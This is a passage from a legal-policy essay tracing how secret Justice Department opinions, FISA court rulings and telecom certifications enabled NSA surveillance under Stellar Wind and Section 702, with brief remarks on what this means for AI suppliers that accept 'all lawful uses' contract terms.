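Goldsmith had not applied OLC's usual standard, either. The full inspectors general's report stayed secret until the Justice Department's inspector general (2015) released a partly declassified version. According to a passage quoted by the blog emptywheel (2015), OLC looks for the "best view of the law" when officials are considering a new action. When the action was already under way, it asked only whether reasonable legal arguments could support continuing it. Goldsmith told investigators that OLC almost never reviews actions already under way, because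 the pressure to say yes to the president would lower the standard. An agency that acts before asking for a full opinion therefore gets an easier test.

### The argument from the 2001 authorization to use force

On 6 May 2004, Goldsmith and Philbin finished their replacement opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Review of the Legality of the STELLAR WIND Program* (2004). It relied mainly on a resolution of Congress, signed by Bush a week after the attacks, that allowed him to use "all necessary and appropriate force" against those responsible. The resolution does not mention surveillance, but Goldsmith argued that Congress must have included interception when it authorized force, because armies have always intercepted enemy messages and American presidents did so in both world wars. He also argued that the resolution prevailed over FISA where they conflicted, because it was the later and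 more specific law.

Goldsmith addressed two objections that Yoo had not. The first was based on the 15-day rule. He replied that the period was there to give Congress time to pass special legislation for a particular war, and that the force resolution was such legislation. The second was that Congress had amended FISA several weeks after passing the resolution, which would have been pointless if the resolution had already lifted FISA's restrictions. He answered that the amendments applied to all foreign intelligence work, while the resolution applied only to the conflict with al-Qaeda.

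In case this argument failed, Goldsmith had a fallback similar to Yoo's. He said that the resolution at least made FISA ambiguous enough to read in the president's favor, and that FISA would otherwise be unconstitutional as applied to enemy communications in wartime. But he acknowledged, as Yoo had not, that the rule about avoiding constitutional conflicts does not permit rewriting what Congress has clearly said.

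*The New York Times* revealed the interception in December 2005. The Department of Justice responded in January 2006 with a white paper that reused much of Goldsmith's reasoning and tied it more closely to FISA's words. FISA punished surveillance "except as authorized by statute", and the department argued that the force resolution was such a statute. It also cited a new precedent, *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), in which five Supreme Court justices found that the resolution authorized the military to detain a US citizen captured in Afghanistan, although the resolution does not mention detention. The department argued that intercepting the enemy's communications is as ordinary a part of war as detaining its fighters.

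The exclusivity rule was the main difficulty because it lists only FISA and the criminal wiretap laws. The department conceded that this made the exception "less clear", but thought it implausible that Congress in 1978 had meant to stop later Congresses from authorizing surveillance by other statutes. That is a fair point about the power of later Congresses, but it doesn't show that Congress used this power in its 2001 resolution, which does not mention wiretaps.

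Critics could also point out that in March 2004 Bush told Comey he would shut the program down if he couldn't get Congress to "fix" FISA by 6 May. Congress would have had little to fix if the 2001 resolution had already lifted FISA's restrictions. Congress passed no amendment by 6 May, and Goldsmith signed his opinion that day.

The theory also fit the program's scope poorly. The 2004 opinion covered al-Qaeda and its affiliates, but also other international terrorist groups that the president judged to be in armed conflict with the United States. As emptywheel (2011) noted, that goes beyond a resolution aimed at those responsible for the September attacks. The public saw a legal defense of only part of the program. The white paper dealt only with surveillance linked to al-Qaeda, and in testimony the next month Gonzales (2006), by then attorney general, limited his legal analysis to activities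 the president had publicly confirmed.

In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), a case about military trials, the Supreme Court weakened the argument by declining to read the same resolution as implicitly overriding limits in an existing statute. A district judge in Detroit held the surveillance itself unlawful in 2006, but an appeals court dismissed the case the following year because the plaintiffs could not show that the NSA had intercepted their communications, and no higher court ruled on whether the surveillance was legal. In August 2007 Congress passed a temporary amendment to FISA covering surveillance conducted from inside the United States and aimed at people believed to be abroad. In July 2008, after the amendment had expired, Congress gave the government broader power to intercept international communications than Bush's acknowledged program had used. Supporters can reasonably say that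 the elected branches eventually agreed on the policy, although Congress did not vote on it until nearly six years after the program began.

The reading from 2004 and 2006 is much stronger than Yoo's. It engages with the text, and the government was willing to defend it in public. Yoo's successors in his own office reviewed his reading and rejected it. But each reading in turn determined what the NSA could do, and someone outside the government who read FISA in 2002 could not have guessed either one.

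### How an opinion binds and how it ends

Opinions from the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) bind the executive branch because the attorney general has delegated legal advice to the office and agencies follow its opinions by long custom. Officials who rely on an opinion in good faith also have good reason to expect that the Justice Department will not prosecute them. The attorney general or the president can overrule OLC, as President Bush did for six days in March 2004, but no one outside the executive branch can appeal its opinions.

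OLC can withdraw an opinion it decides is wrong, but no rule sets a deadline. In a memorandum dated five days before Bush left office, Bradbury wrote that certain propositions in nine opinions from 2001 to 2003 "should not be treated as authoritative for any purpose". The Justice Department published the opinions that March.

An opinion can also remain valid while nobody uses it. In *Executive Still Hiding Its Phone Dragnet Self-Authorization* (2014), emptywheel reports that Caroline Krass, a former acting head of OLC, indicated to a senator that Goldsmith's 2004 opinion was still active. She suggested the government was not relying on the opinion, because by then the government was collecting the same phone records under FISA. If that is right, repealing the FISA authority would not by itself have removed the government's claimed legal basis.

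Outsiders waited years to check any of this. When a researcher requested Yoo's 2001 memorandum, the Justice Department released eight partial sentences from its 21 pages, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Govt Will Not Declassify 2001 Opinion on Surveillance*. A much fuller version came out in May 2018, more than 16 years after Yoo wrote it.

### Executive interpretation since 2025

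President Trump signed Executive Order 14215 on 18 February 2025. Most of it concerns White House control over independent regulatory agencies, but one section covers the whole executive branch. That section makes the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general "controlling on all employees in the conduct of their official duties". Employees may not present a different interpretation as the position of the United States without permission from either of them.

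Much of this was already the practice, and Goldsmith had said something similar about Bush's determination in 2004. The order also does not forbid an official to argue in private that the president is wrong, as Comey did, or to resign. But Mueller believed he had an independent duty to ensure that the FBI's work was legal, whatever the president had decided. That position is harder to hold under the order, which is a written instruction to the contrary.

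Three days later, Defense Secretary Hegseth moved to replace the judge advocates general of the Army, Navy and Air Force, the most senior uniformed lawyers in those services. He said he did not want lawyers who were roadblocks to the commander in chief's orders. Federal law forbids Defense Department officials to interfere with these lawyers' independent advice but does not guarantee their jobs. New appointees may give equally candid advice. Still, the refusals of 2004 depended on officials willing to lose their posts, and the replacements showed that the department would readily remove such people.

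The clearest recent parallel to Stellar Wind concerns lethal force. On 2 September 2025, the US military began attacking boats that the administration said were carrying drugs from Latin America. The administration told Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels, and OLC supported the strikes in a classified opinion. In November, *The Washington Post* reported that, according to the opinion, military personnel who took part would not be exposed to prosecution. Many specialists in the law of war rejected the claim of an armed conflict, because smuggling drugs is a crime, not an armed attack. In 2004, Goldsmith could at least cite a resolution authorizing force against al-Qaeda, but Congress had passed no such resolution against the cartels.

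This case also drew internal dissent. NBC News reported in November 2025 that the senior military lawyer at Southern Command, which oversees operations in the region, had questioned the legality of the strikes, and that more senior officials overruled the objection. The strikes went ahead. Unlike in 2004, the known objection came from well below the top of the legal hierarchy, and OLC disagreed with it.

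The government has published some of its recent legal reasoning. In January 2026, after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, the Justice Department released a redacted OLC opinion from the previous month. OLC had concluded that the president could order the operation without Congress's approval because it would not amount to war in the constitutional sense. Also in January, the Associated Press reported on a May 2025 memorandum in which the head of Immigration and Customs Enforcement told officers they could force their way into the homes of people with final deportation orders, using a warrant signed by an immigration official rather than a judge. Lawyers at the Department of Homeland Security had recently decided that the Constitution allowed this. Whistleblowers said the agency had shown the memorandum to relatively few people.

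These episodes show that secret or barely circulated readings of the law continued after the Bush administration, and that they also covered lethal force and searches of homes. They don't show how often executive branch lawyers stretch the law, because aggressive opinions are more likely to leak.

### What *Loper Bright* changes

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference. Under that practice, named after a 1984 case, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute that it administered. Judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means. On its face, this takes interpretive authority away from the executive. An agency that stretches a statute to support a regulation is more likely to lose in court than before.

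The change matters little for opinions such as Yoo's, which never drew their power from *Chevron* deference. Judges had always decided constitutional questions for themselves, and they did not owe deference to the Justice Department's reading of criminal penalties like those in FISA. A court that reviewed Yoo's memorandum in 2002 could have rejected it under the old rule, but the obstacle was getting a court to review it.

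*Loper Bright* does not remove that obstacle. The decision rests on the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute for challenging agency decisions in court. The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), which Goldsmith cited in his 2004 opinion, that the president is not an agency under that act. The act also excludes military authority exercised in the field in time of war. An OLC opinion is usually only advice, so a plaintiff has to challenge the action that follows from it and establish standing, which is very difficult when the action is secret.

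*Loper Bright* could matter if a dispute over an AI system did reach a judge, because the court would not have to accept OLC's answer on whether a use was "lawful." The decision still lets judges give weight to an executive interpretation that was issued around the time the statute passed and has stayed consistent since. Yoo's reading of FISA would have received little weight on that ground, because he wrote it 23 years after Congress passed the law, to support a program that had already begun.

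## How secret court rulings approved the bulk collection of phone records

Besides intercepting messages, Stellar Wind collected records of Americans' phone calls and internet communications in bulk. Between 2004 and 2006, the government moved this collection from the president's authority to orders of the FISA court. The court accepted an interpretation of the word "relevant" that let the NSA collect the records of nearly every call in the country, even though review by federal judges, who don't work for the president, should have been a large improvement on Yoo's memorandum. The public did not learn of this interpretation for seven years.

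### How a FISA court proceeding works

The chief justice chooses the court's 11 judges from the federal district courts, and a single judge usually decides each application. The best account of how the judges worked in this period is the *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent executive-branch agency that reviews counterterrorism programs. The board's members read classified rulings and spoke to former judges of the court.

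Government lawyers submit a proposed application. A lawyer on the court's staff checks whether it meets FISA's requirements, and the judge may hold a hearing and question officials. The staff lawyers look for flaws in the government's argument, but they don't act as opposing counsel. When the board reported, the judges had no procedure under FISA for inviting outsiders to comment before approving an application. Communications companies had a limited right to appeal, and the court of review above the FISA court had issued only two decisions since 1978.

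Ordinary judges also hear only one side when the police ask for a search warrant. The judge applies a familiar standard to facts about one suspect, who can challenge the search later if prosecutors use the evidence. The FISA court's work was similar until 2004, when the government first asked it to approve a program of bulk collection. Such a request requires a judge to decide what the statute allows the government to do to millions of people who will never hear of the case. Former judges told the board that they were quite comfortable hearing only from the government on individual requests, but that opposing views would have greatly helped them decide on new programs.

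### How "relevant" came to cover nearly every call

Congress first gave the FBI access to business records under FISA in 1998, but only records from carriers, hotels, storage facilities and vehicle rental firms. The FBI also needed specific facts suggesting that the person concerned was a foreign power or its agent. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, passed after the September 11 attacks, extended this access to "any tangible things" and dropped the requirement for facts about the person. In March 2006, after months of argument over whether Section 215 was too broad, Congress appeared to narrow it by requiring the government to show reasonable grounds to believe that the records were "relevant to an authorized investigation".

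The FISA court had already interpreted the same word, "relevant", in another part of FISA. In July 2004 Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, who had received Yoo's letter two years earlier, approved the bulk collection of internet metadata, such as the "to" and "from" lines of emails. She acknowledged that this was an "exceptionally broad form of collection" and that only a very small percentage of the records would be directly relevant to an investigation. But she ruled that all of the records were relevant because the NSA needed them to find the few that mattered. She deferred to senior officials on whether the method would work. Her order allowed the NSA to collect only from channels relatively likely to carry terrorist messages, and analysts could look no more than two steps away from a suspect.

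After *The New York Times* exposed part of Stellar Wind in December 2005, phone companies grew uneasy about handing over call records without a court order, so the government asked the FISA court for one. Its legal memorandum of 23 May 2006 relied heavily on Kollar-Kotelly's ruling. The government conceded that most of the records would have nothing to do with terrorism, but argued that all of them were relevant because its method of analysis worked only on bulk data.

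Judge Malcolm Howard signed the order the next day. It ran to ten pages, mostly rules for handling the records, and he wrote no opinion explaining why the statute allowed the program. A single day may understate the scrutiny, since the court's staff normally sees an application in draft. But the memorandum shows how much a judge can miss by hearing one side. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, government lawyers did not discuss four difficulties:

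- The 2004 program took data from selected channels, whereas this one would take nearly everything from the companies concerned.
- The application asked for new records every day for 90 days. Nothing in Section 215 clearly allowed a court to order records that did not exist yet.
- Section 215 provides for the FBI to receive the records, but these would go to the NSA.
- A separate privacy statute forbids phone companies to give the government customer records except in listed circumstances, and a Section 215 order isn't on the list.

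An opposing lawyer would probably have raised all of these points at once. The government told the court about the privacy statute in late 2008, more than two years after the first order. The board later relied on the last three points when it concluded that the program was unlawful.

Congress could not object either. While members were debating how to limit Section 215, executive branch lawyers were planning to base the phone program on it. Because the plan was classified, the public debate left out what would soon be the statute's most important use.

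### The court's explanation in August 2013

FISA court judges renewed the order about every 90 days. *The Guardian* revealed the program on 5 June 2013, using documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. That August, Judge Claire Eagan wrote the first opinion explaining why the court thought Section 215 allowed it. She reasoned that because terrorists' calls were somewhere among everyone else's, the NSA could find them only by gathering all the records and searching outward from known suspects. She concluded that the whole collection was relevant to the investigation because it was necessary to it. She supported this conclusion by quoting the government's 2006 memorandum, which said that all the records were relevant "because the success of this investigative tool depends on bulk collection".

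This reading has some support. Courts often let investigators demand large sets of documents knowing that most will prove useless, and the FISA court's orders restricted what analysts could look at once the NSA had the records. A federal district judge in New York accepted the argument in December 2013, after hearing from both sides. Two of the oversight board's five members declined to join its finding that the program was illegal. By the government's count in January 2014, 15 FISA court judges had approved the program on 36 occasions. Those approvals are weaker support than they appear, because the judges had heard only from the government and later judges could rely on earlier approvals.

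The board's majority called the argument circular because the government had built a tool that works by collecting everything, then cited the tool as the reason everything was relevant. On that reasoning, the board wrote, "relevant" covers as much data as the government's technology can take in and search. Terrorists also use banks, hotels and libraries, so the same argument would cover everyone's bank, hotel and library records once the government had software to search them.

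An AI model is software of that kind. If judges accept that whatever data an effective tool needs is relevant, then a supplier that improves its model also expands what the government may lawfully collect, even though Congress hasn't changed the law. A contract term that permits "all lawful uses" would then permit more as well.

### What one starting number opened up

Searches of the phone database had to begin with a number that one of 22 NSA officials had approved. The official needed "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that the number was associated with a terrorist organization. From there an analyst could follow calls outward for three steps, or "hops". The board illustrated the effect by supposing that every phone number has 75 contacts that haven't yet appeared in the search:

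| Hop | Calculation | Phone numbers reached |
|---|---|---|
| First | 75 | 75 |
| Second | 75 × 75 | 5,625 |
| Third | 75 × 75 × 75 | 421,875 |

Only the starting number had to meet the test of suspicion. The example overstates the total if people in the same circle call each other, because their contacts overlap, and understates it if the suspect called a busy business line. Either way, the third hop adds most of the numbers. The 2004 internet order allowed only two hops. The government justified a third for phones by arguing that phone users, unlike email users, don't receive spam from people who contact huge numbers of strangers.

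The NSA used fewer than 300 starting numbers in 2012. The board estimated that, on the same assumptions, a year's searches would return records involving more than 120 million phone numbers. From late 2012, the court let the NSA run these searches automatically and keep the results in a separate database called the "corporate store". Analysts could search that database for any valid foreign intelligence purpose, even without suspicion about the number they entered. The court's orders did not require the NSA to record who had looked at what.

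The phone records program produced modest results. In its first three years with court approval, the NSA sent other agencies 277 reports containing about 2,900 phone numbers. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found one case in seven years in which the program had arguably helped to identify an unknown terrorism suspect. He was not planning an attack, and the FBI might well have found him anyway. These results weaken the legal case for the program as well as the policy case, because the court had found bulk collection necessary largely on the word of the officials who wanted it.

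### What the judges did when they learned the facts

In January 2009 the Justice Department told the court that the NSA had been breaking the court's orders every day. An automated "alert list" compared incoming call records with almost 18,000 phone numbers, of which fewer than 2,000 had met the required standard of suspicion. The NSA's explanation relied on its own legal interpretation of the orders, which restricted access to "archived" data. The agency said it had understood this to exclude records that were still arriving.

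Judge Reggie Walton replied that this explanation "strains credulity", since it would make the central safeguard optional. More violations came out over the following months. Over five days in 2008, 31 analysts had searched the records without realizing it. The NSA had also put unfiltered search results, including information about Americans, in a database that other agencies could use. General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, told the court that no single person had fully understood how the system worked.

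Walton wrote that he no longer had confidence in the government's efforts to comply. For about six months he made the NSA get the court's approval for each number it wanted to search. But he let the collection itself continue, citing the government's repeated statements that it was vital to national security. In September 2009 he allowed the NSA to approve its own searches again, under more detailed rules. The board saw no evidence of bad faith and attributed the violations to the program's size and complexity.

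In October 2011, Judge John Bates went further and held that the NSA's procedures for handling bundles of messages collected under Section 702 of FISA violated both FISA and the Fourth Amendment. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, allows the attorney general and the director of national intelligence to authorize surveillance of foreigners abroad for up to a year at a time. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) explains that the FISA court approves the general procedures rather than each target. The government had told Bates that some of the NSA's equipment was picking up these bundles, which included tens of thousands of messages a year sent entirely between people in the United States. He noted that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about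 the scope of a major collection program. The NSA tightened its procedures, and Bates approved them the next month.

These rulings are evidence that the law imposes some limits, since judges sitting in secret found against the government and officials changed what they were doing. But in both cases the court learned of the problem because the government reported it, in the first case more than two years after the violations began. The FISA court has no investigators of its own, and Walton wrote that it "must rely heavily on the government" to monitor the program. He and Bates objected to how the NSA was handling data, but neither reconsidered whether "relevant" could cover bulk collection.

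### Why ordinary courts ruled so late

In February 2013, just over three months before the Snowden disclosures, the Supreme Court closed the usual route for challenging surveillance in court. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International*, lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702 because they regularly spoke to the kind of foreigners it targeted. The justices held by five votes to four that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, because they could only guess whom the government was targeting and so could not show that interception of their communications was "certainly impending". The majority added that courts should not find standing just because nobody would otherwise be able to sue.

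Snowden's documents included the missing proof for the phone program, a FISA court order requiring a Verizon company to hand over all its call records. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) was a Verizon customer. In May 2015, in *ACLU v. Clapper*, a federal appeals court in New York held unanimously that Section 215 did not authorize the program. It called the government's interpretation of relevance "unprecedented and unwarranted". The judges also rejected the government's argument that Congress had endorsed this interpretation by extending Section 215 in 2010 and 2011. They reasoned that Congress could hardly endorse an interpretation that the public and many of its own members did not know about.

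The appeals court ruled nearly nine years after Howard's order. It mostly compared the statute with what the government was doing, which required no secret evidence or special expertise. But it needed a plaintiff, and it got one through Snowden's leak, for which the government charged him with espionage.

A criminal defendant can sometimes challenge surveillance without a leak, because prosecutors have to disclose when their evidence comes from Section 702. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International*, the Justice Department argued that this requirement would allow courts to review the law, but it did not begin giving such notices until October 2013. Agron Hasbajrami pleaded guilty to a terrorism charge in 2012 and learned only in 2014 that evidence in his case had come from Section 702. In a ruling unsealed in January 2025, a federal judge in Brooklyn held that the FBI had needed a warrant to search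 the Section 702 database for his communications, but she refused to exclude the evidence because the agents had acted in good faith.

### What the USA FREEDOM Act changed

Congress ended bulk collection under Section 215 in June 2015, a month after the appeals court ruled. Under the USA FREEDOM Act, phone companies kept the records, and the government had to request them using a specific term, such as a phone number. To address secret interpretation, the act also requires the executive branch to review significant FISA court opinions for declassification and publish as much of them as it can. For the same reason, the court must appoint an outside advocate, known as an amicus, when an application raises a new or significant question of law, unless a judge decides that this isn't appropriate.

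The advocates now take part in important cases. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025), for example, names the advocates the court appointed to help it review the government's annual application. Judges have also continued to find fault with the government. Lawfare reports that in 2018 the court found that the FBI's procedures for Section 702 data fell short of what the law required. The remaining weakness is that advocates see only what the government shows the court. An advocate in 2006 could have pointed out the missing privacy statute, but probably not the alert list, which the Justice Department seems not to have understood until 2009.

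Publication has been less consistent. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, reported in *The New Era of Secret Law* (2016) that about 30 significant FISA court rulings from before the Snowden disclosures were still secret. She also found at least 74 unpublished OLC documents on national security from 2002 to 2009. The 2015 act does not cover OLC opinions, so the executive branch's own interpretations of the law can stay secret even when the court's are published.

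The law now sets a 180-day limit for releasing recent rulings. In 2025 the government met it with two days to spare, when the Office of the Director of National Intelligence released the court's March opinion on 12 September (ODNI 2025). The government missed the limit in 2026.

### Section 702 and the unpublished ruling of March 2026

Surveillance under Section 702 also captures the messages of Americans who communicate with its foreign targets. Officials can search these messages for a particular American without a warrant. In 2024 Congress required FBI agents to record their reasons for such a search and get approval first. According to the Brennan Center, Justice Department overseers learned that August that the FBI was using a "filtering" tool that let agents bypass these rules, and that nobody was counting or tracking the searches made with it. The public found out from the opinion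 released in September 2025.

On 17 March 2026 the FISA court approved Section 702 for another year but found serious problems with filtering tools. The ruling is still secret, and the best public description of it is second-hand, in VPNLab.io's *Senators say the Trump administration is illegally hiding a FISA court ruling* (2026), which summarizes reporting by WIRED. The filters let analysts pull out Americans' messages without the approvals, written reasons or records that the law requires. The American Prospect (2026) relays a *New York Times* report that the court told agencies to re-engineer the tools to comply with the rules for queries about Americans. The dispute therefore appears to be about the meaning of another ordinary word, "query". If filtering a set of messages by an American's name is not a query, the safeguards Congress wrote in 2024 don't apply to it.

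The court again did its job once it knew the facts. The Republican chairman and Democratic vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee then asked for the opinion within 15 days, so that senators could read it before voting on whether to renew Section 702. *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, includes the text of their letter. The administration refused, as Wyden (2026) told colleagues in a letter of 3 June. He could describe the court's findings only in a separate classified letter, which they had to read in a secure office.

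Congress let Section 702 expire on 12 June, which McKinney (2026) celebrated on behalf of a digital rights group in *Victory! 702 has Expired!*. The surveillance continued, and existing court orders allow it until 17 March 2027, according to Sledge (2026) in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. The government missed the 13 September deadline for publishing the FISA Court opinion, as Baratta (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*. EPIC, a privacy organization, sued for the opinion on 24 November and described the March order as the only legal document allowing the program to continue.

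If a supplier's contract defines its limits by reference to FISA, as OpenAI's does, the supplier is relying on a statute that has partly lapsed and on a ruling it cannot look up.

Supporters of Section 702 want to renew it before the new Congress meets in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, has said that "a very different 702" would emerge if the vote waited until next year. If he is right, the law's terms could depend on whether legislators vote before or after the ruling comes out.

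Another response to the lapse resembles the events of 2001. In June two Republican committee chairmen, Cotton and Grassley, asked the administration to look for other lawful ways to collect the same intelligence and, "if necessary, draft a new Executive Order." They specified that the order should be lawful and constitutional, but executive branch lawyers would be the first to decide whether it was.

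### Undisclosed interpretations and the oversight board

In a Senate speech recorded in the Congressional Record (2026), Wyden also warned that several administrations had relied on a secret interpretation of Section 702 that directly affects Americans' privacy. This interpretation is separate from the March ruling, and Wyden has asked for years for it to be declassified. When it is, he said in a passage quoted in *Sen. Wyden Warns of Another Section 702 Abuse* (Schneier, 2026), Americans "will be stunned that it took so long".

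Outsiders can't check this, and Wyden is campaigning for stricter limits on Section 702, but he has been right before. In May 2011 he told the Senate that when Americans discovered how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, "they will be stunned and they will be angry". He could not say more without revealing classified information, and few people knew what he meant until Snowden's documents appeared two years later. Bishop Hoadly's view that lawmakers could reverse a bad interpretation because they could see what was going on doesn't account for this secrecy. Wyden knew about the interpretation as a member of the Intelligence Committee, but he could not explain it to voters, or in public to most of his colleagues, and he could not get it corrected.

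Dakota Rudesill, a law professor at Ohio State University, argued in *Coming to Terms with Secret Law* (2015) that all three branches of government produce secret law, including Congress through classified annexes to its reports. He accepted some secrecy because publishing certain rules would reveal intelligence methods, but suggested that secret law should always give way to public law when the two conflict. That rule is hard to apply to the phone records case, because neither the government nor the court acknowledged a conflict. Both held that they were applying the published word "relevant". The oversight board proposed a stricter test, under which the government should not base a continuing program that affects Americans' rights on an interpretation "not apparent from a natural reading of the text".

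In January 2025 President Trump removed that board's three Democrats, which left one member and no quorum, so the board could not open new investigations or issue reports in its own name. Two of the three sued, and in May 2025 Judge Walton, who had dealt with the NSA's violations in 2009, ruled that the removals were unlawful. An appeals court suspended his ruling that July.

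## What telephone companies did when told that surveillance was lawful

The NSA needed phone companies for Stellar Wind because private firms own the switches that carry most international calls. Three of them could give it access to about 81% of the calls into and out of the United States, according to a leaked 2009 working draft by the NSA Office of the Inspector General. The draft refers to them only as Companies A, B and C. Their executives had to decide whether to take the government's word that the surveillance was legal and help with it. An AI supplier is in a similar position when it accepts "all lawful uses" for classified work.

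### How a certificate protects a company that helps

A company that helps the government intercept calls without proper authority can face prosecution and lawsuits from its customers. Congress wrote an exception into section 2511(2)(a)(ii) of the federal criminal code. Under the U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023), a company may provide information, facilities or technical help once it has received either of two documents:

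- a court order directing it to help, signed by the judge; or
- a written certification, from the attorney general or certain other officials, that the law requires no warrant or court order, that the government has met all statutory requirements, and that it needs the specified help.

Each document must describe the help and state how long it will last. Nobody can then sue the company for helping within those terms. The company must also keep the surveillance secret, with a narrow exception for legal process.

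If the attorney general certifies that no warrant is needed to copy a customer's calls, and a court later holds that one was, the customer can't recover damages from the phone company and has to pursue the government instead. The company has to check that the right official signed the certificate and that it covers the help the company is giving, but it doesn't have to check whether the certificate is right about the law.

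This is a formal version of good-faith reliance, the idea that someone who honestly and reasonably acts on an official assurance shouldn't be penalized if the assurance turns out to be wrong.

### What the companies received after 2001

Companies A and B had offered to help before President Bush authorized Stellar Wind on 4 October 2001. After he did, NSA staff approached all three companies and made clear that taking part was voluntary. All three agreed and began collecting before the first written requests, dated 16 October, arrived. By December 2006 the NSA had sent 147 such requests to five companies. It sent each main partner a new one whenever Bush renewed the program.

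In the first letters, NSA director Michael Hayden wrote that the president had authorized the assistance under Article II of the Constitution, with the legal concurrence of the attorney general. Letters in 2002 added that the attorney general had found it a lawful exercise of the president's powers as commander in chief. This repeated the conclusion of Yoo's memorandum but left out its reasoning. The letters were not certificates under section 2511. Yoo did not think the program could meet FISA's standards, so an attorney general could have certified that the government had met "all statutory requirements" only by accepting Yoo's view that FISA did not bind the president.

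The companies had little chance of seeing the reasoning, because even the NSA's lawyers couldn't get it. When the agency's general counsel asked for the OLC opinion, the vice president's counsel refused but read him a few paragraphs over a secure phone line. A second request, in December 2003, also failed. The NSA's inspector general called it "strange" that the agency had to run a secret program "that everyone knew presented legal questions" without learning the legal theory. He and the agency's lawyers still said they could judge the program's legality for themselves. The companies were less able to do so. Hayden needed White House approval to brief their outside lawyers, and nobody at Company D, an internet provider, had the clearance to store its letters, so the NSA kept them.

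In June 2003, citing its possible liability, Company C sought firmer assurance by asking for a written opinion from Attorney General Ashcroft and an order to comply. Ashcroft replied on 8 August that the government's request to the company was a lawful exercise of the president's Article II authority, and directed the company to comply. That month, Patrick Philbin began raising concerns with Ashcroft about the program's legal basis.

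### The letter of March 2004

Gonzales, the White House counsel, signed the March 2004 renewal in place of the Justice Department. In its letters of 12 March, the NSA told the companies that the counsel to the president had approved the program's form and legality. Its earlier letters had cited the attorney general.

A company lawyer who compared the new letter with the previous one would have seen that the White House counsel had signed it in place of the attorney general. The lawyer could not have known from this change that the Justice Department's leaders considered part of the program illegal and were ready to resign. All three companies kept supplying the content of calls until January 2007.

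Companies A, B and C did not receive formal certificates until 24 January 2006, a month after *The New York Times* exposed the program. Gonzales, by then attorney general, certified that no warrant "was or is required". Section 2511 protects a company that "has been provided with" a certificate, so it is doubtful that one signed in 2006 could cover help given in 2001.

### Qwest and the other companies that declined

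*USA Today* reported in May 2006 that Qwest, a phone company based in Denver, had refused to give its customers' call records to the NSA. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, Qwest's lawyers asked the agency to take the request to the FISA court, but the agency refused because the court might not agree. The agency also rejected a suggestion that it get a letter from the attorney general's office. A lawyer for Joseph Nacchio, Qwest's former chief executive, said that Nacchio had asked whether the government had a warrant or other legal process, learned that it had none, and concluded that handing over the records would violate federal telecommunications law.

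The inspector general's draft describes a similar refusal by an unnamed Company E. The NSA asked the company for call records to help protect the 2002 Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City. Its chief executive agreed in February 2002, but its general counsel eventually decided against helping. Company E may be Qwest, which was the main local phone company in Utah. If so, the draft contradicts the claim that Nacchio refused from the start.

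Two other companies did not take part after raising legal questions. Company F requested a letter from the attorney general certifying that the program was legal. Its chief executive later agreed to help, but the NSA's general counsel said that concerns about liability kept the company from ever taking part. Company G's general counsel wanted an opinion from outside lawyers. The NSA decided that the help the company could offer did not justify the risk of telling more people about the program, and stopped seeking it.

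These refusals show that companies could say no, at least in a voluntary program. But the NSA already had its three main partners, and a company that wanted independent advice could lose its place in the program.

### *Hepting v. AT&T*

After the disclosure, customers filed more than forty lawsuits against phone and internet companies. In *Hepting v. AT&T*, the plaintiffs alleged that the company had given the NSA direct access to nearly all the communications passing through its main domestic facilities. Their evidence included documents about equipment in a San Francisco building, which came from Mark Klein, a former AT&T technician.

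AT&T argued that carriers had a common law immunity, one that judges rather than Congress had created. It said this immunity applied "whether or not the surveillance was lawful", as long as the officials who asked for help had assured the carrier that it was. Judge Vaughn Walker of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the argument in *Hepting v. AT&T Corporation* in July 2006.

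AT&T's best precedents came from wiretaps under President Nixon. Judges had cleared a phone company that installed a tap, citing its "limited technical role" and its "reasonable expectation of legality". It had not chosen the suspects or listened to the calls. Walker replied that there was "a world of difference" between a single wiretap and the alleged collection of nearly all customers' communications. He added that Congress had since created the certificate. If any official assurance were enough, the government and the companies would not need to follow the procedure Congress had laid down.

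Walker asked whether AT&T could have refused to give the government access. Its lawyer said it could have, and certainly would have if it had believed anything illegal was happening. But a company's belief about legality may come from the same officials who are asking for its help, which would weaken that safeguard.

The government also intervened in *Hepting* to invoke the state secrets privilege, its power to keep evidence out of court when disclosure would harm national security. It did the same in related suits, as Judge Kennelly explained in *Terkel v. AT&T Corp*, a case about call records. Judge Walker refused to dismiss *Hepting* on that ground, and the government and AT&T appealed, but Congress acted before the appeals court ruled.

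### What the immunity of 2008 required

The government treated the companies' involvement as secret, so the privilege prevented a company from showing in court that it had a valid certificate or that it had never helped. The suits together sought hundreds of billions of dollars, according to *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 Amendments Act of 2007* (2007), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's report on an early version of the law.

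The FISA Amendments Act, passed in July 2008, solved this by letting the attorney general speak for the companies. A court had to dismiss a suit if he certified at least one of five things about the company:

1. It had helped under an order of the FISA court.
2. It had helped under a section 2511 certificate, or a similar written certification for customer records.
3. It had helped under a directive that FISA allows the government to issue without a warrant.
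4. It had helped with the president's program after written assurances.
5. It had not given the alleged help at all.

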